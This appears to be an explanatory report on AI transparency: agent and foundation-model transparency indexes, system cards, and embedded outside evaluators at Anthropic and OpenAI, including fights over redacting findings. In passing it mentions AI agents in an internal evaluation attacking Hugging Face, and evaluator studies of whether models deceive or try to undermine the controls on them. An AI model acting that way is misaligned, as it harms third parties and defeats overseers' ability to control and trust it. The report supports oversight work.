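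The Index records documentation and does not test agents, so a product with every field filled in could still be bad. Blank fields can also mislead. Staufer and colleagues recorded information about each agent but not its underlying model, so a product built on a thoroughly documented model could still appear empty. They had good reason to leave the model out, because a safe model can become unsafe once somebody connects it to a payment system. Business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields blank, but some may show test results privately to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and four developers made substantive comments.

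Some developers may lack the information to disclose. A company that sells a tool for building agents cannot foresee every way its customers will use it, and those customers cannot inspect the model, so neither could write a complete disclosure alone. The Index also does not give a reliable trend, because the 2024 edition used different criteria and covered more agents in less depth, although both editions found similar gaps on safety.

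### What the makers of models publish

The companies that develop the models have been scored for transparency for longer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, which range from the sources of training data to the finished model's effects on the economy. Each indicator specifies what a company must disclose to satisfy it.

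| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six |

Changes in method account for part of both the rise in companies' transparency scores in 2024 and the fall in 2025. In 2024, companies could earn points by putting new information in their reports, and each did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators for 2025 and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

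The differences between companies are better evidence, since all of them faced the harder indicators. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, and Mistral was one of the six for which the researchers had to search for information themselves, so its fall may partly reflect less effort spent on the Index. But some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

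A company can also earn a high total score without disclosing what a particular user needs. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, but points for disclosing energy use would not help a planner choose a contract summariser. Evaluations of capabilities and risks would help, and companies usually publish some, but with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a model scored 91% because it is good at the task or because its training data included the answers.

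The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. This fits the economists' account of unravelling, since corporate purchasing departments can insist on documents, unlike people using a free chatbot. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code made companies more open, since those that were already more open may have been more likely to sign.

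### What an outside tester adds to a system card

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, includes METR's summary of its capability assessment. METR (2026) had access to the model through a programming interface for ten business days and used five named tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research. METR states that it did not check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what people intend.

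METR drafted the summary and was not paid for its work, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The summary is therefore a statement both organisations could accept. It has some value because METR could have refused to sign it, but less than a statement written by METR alone would have.

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's claims about its models' aims mainly by reviewing the company's reasoning. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report on misalignment risks to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. A review of this kind can find a gap in an argument but is much less likely to find a bad tendency that the company's own tests missed.

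METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but disagreed about whether they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought plausible. Readers could not have learned this from Anthropic's report alone.

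### The promise to let evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Such evaluators could watch a model develop during training and talk to the staff who build it, instead of testing it for a few days before release. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The accord's steps are voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

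Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators had argued against this sort of commercial tie. Faculty may do honest work, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it wrote a mild report because Anthropic was safe or because Anthropic was a valued client.

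The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings without such control. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full reports. Anthropic's position reportedly softened within days.

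The agreement Anthropic reached with METR in mid-October is the closest so far to what the chief executives promised. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, which is a question about goals and intentions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a shorter project on whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

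| Assessor | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and employees | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
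| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw written reasoning and selected tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

Under OpenAI's other two arrangements, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

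Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics focused on the same gap. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She values those conversations because staff can point out what an outsider has missed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can approve team members in many cases, and that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed.

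OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company with choosing credible assessors voluntarily, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right, since a six-week pilot is a reasonable start but a good deal less than the company promised in September.

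The ban on publishing results about internal models matters more than the short schedule. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, and a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but everyone else will have to trust that committee.

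Some of the terms do let readers draw their own cautious conclusions when OpenAI withholds access or information. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can use something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

### Why developers hold information back

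An assessment published in November shows how much a company may want to keep out of a report, even one it invited. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under an arrangement that predated the embedded programme. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

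METR could state its main conclusions freely, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so a reader who saw all of it might have reached a different estimate.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

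The second reason is a serious one, because a description of which techniques double the pace of research would help every competitor, including less careful ones. But a company with valuable secrets would want to withhold that description anyway, so this reason alone can't show that Anthropic drew the line in the right place. Companies also worry that evaluators might take what they learn to a rival. Reuters reports that the remedies under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from serving two companies at once. The monitoring could discourage staff from speaking openly, whereas the ban would protect secrets without reducing what an evaluator can see.

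These reasons apply to some kinds of information much better than others. A training method may be a trade secret, but disclosing that an agent failed 9 of 100 contract summaries, or that nobody tested it on long contracts, reveals almost nothing about how to build the agent. The need for secrecy therefore does little to explain why most of the agents in the 2025 Index came without safety results.

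METR's report partly compensates for evidence that has to stay private by including a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything redacted. The table shows outsiders what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement of what that evidence showed.
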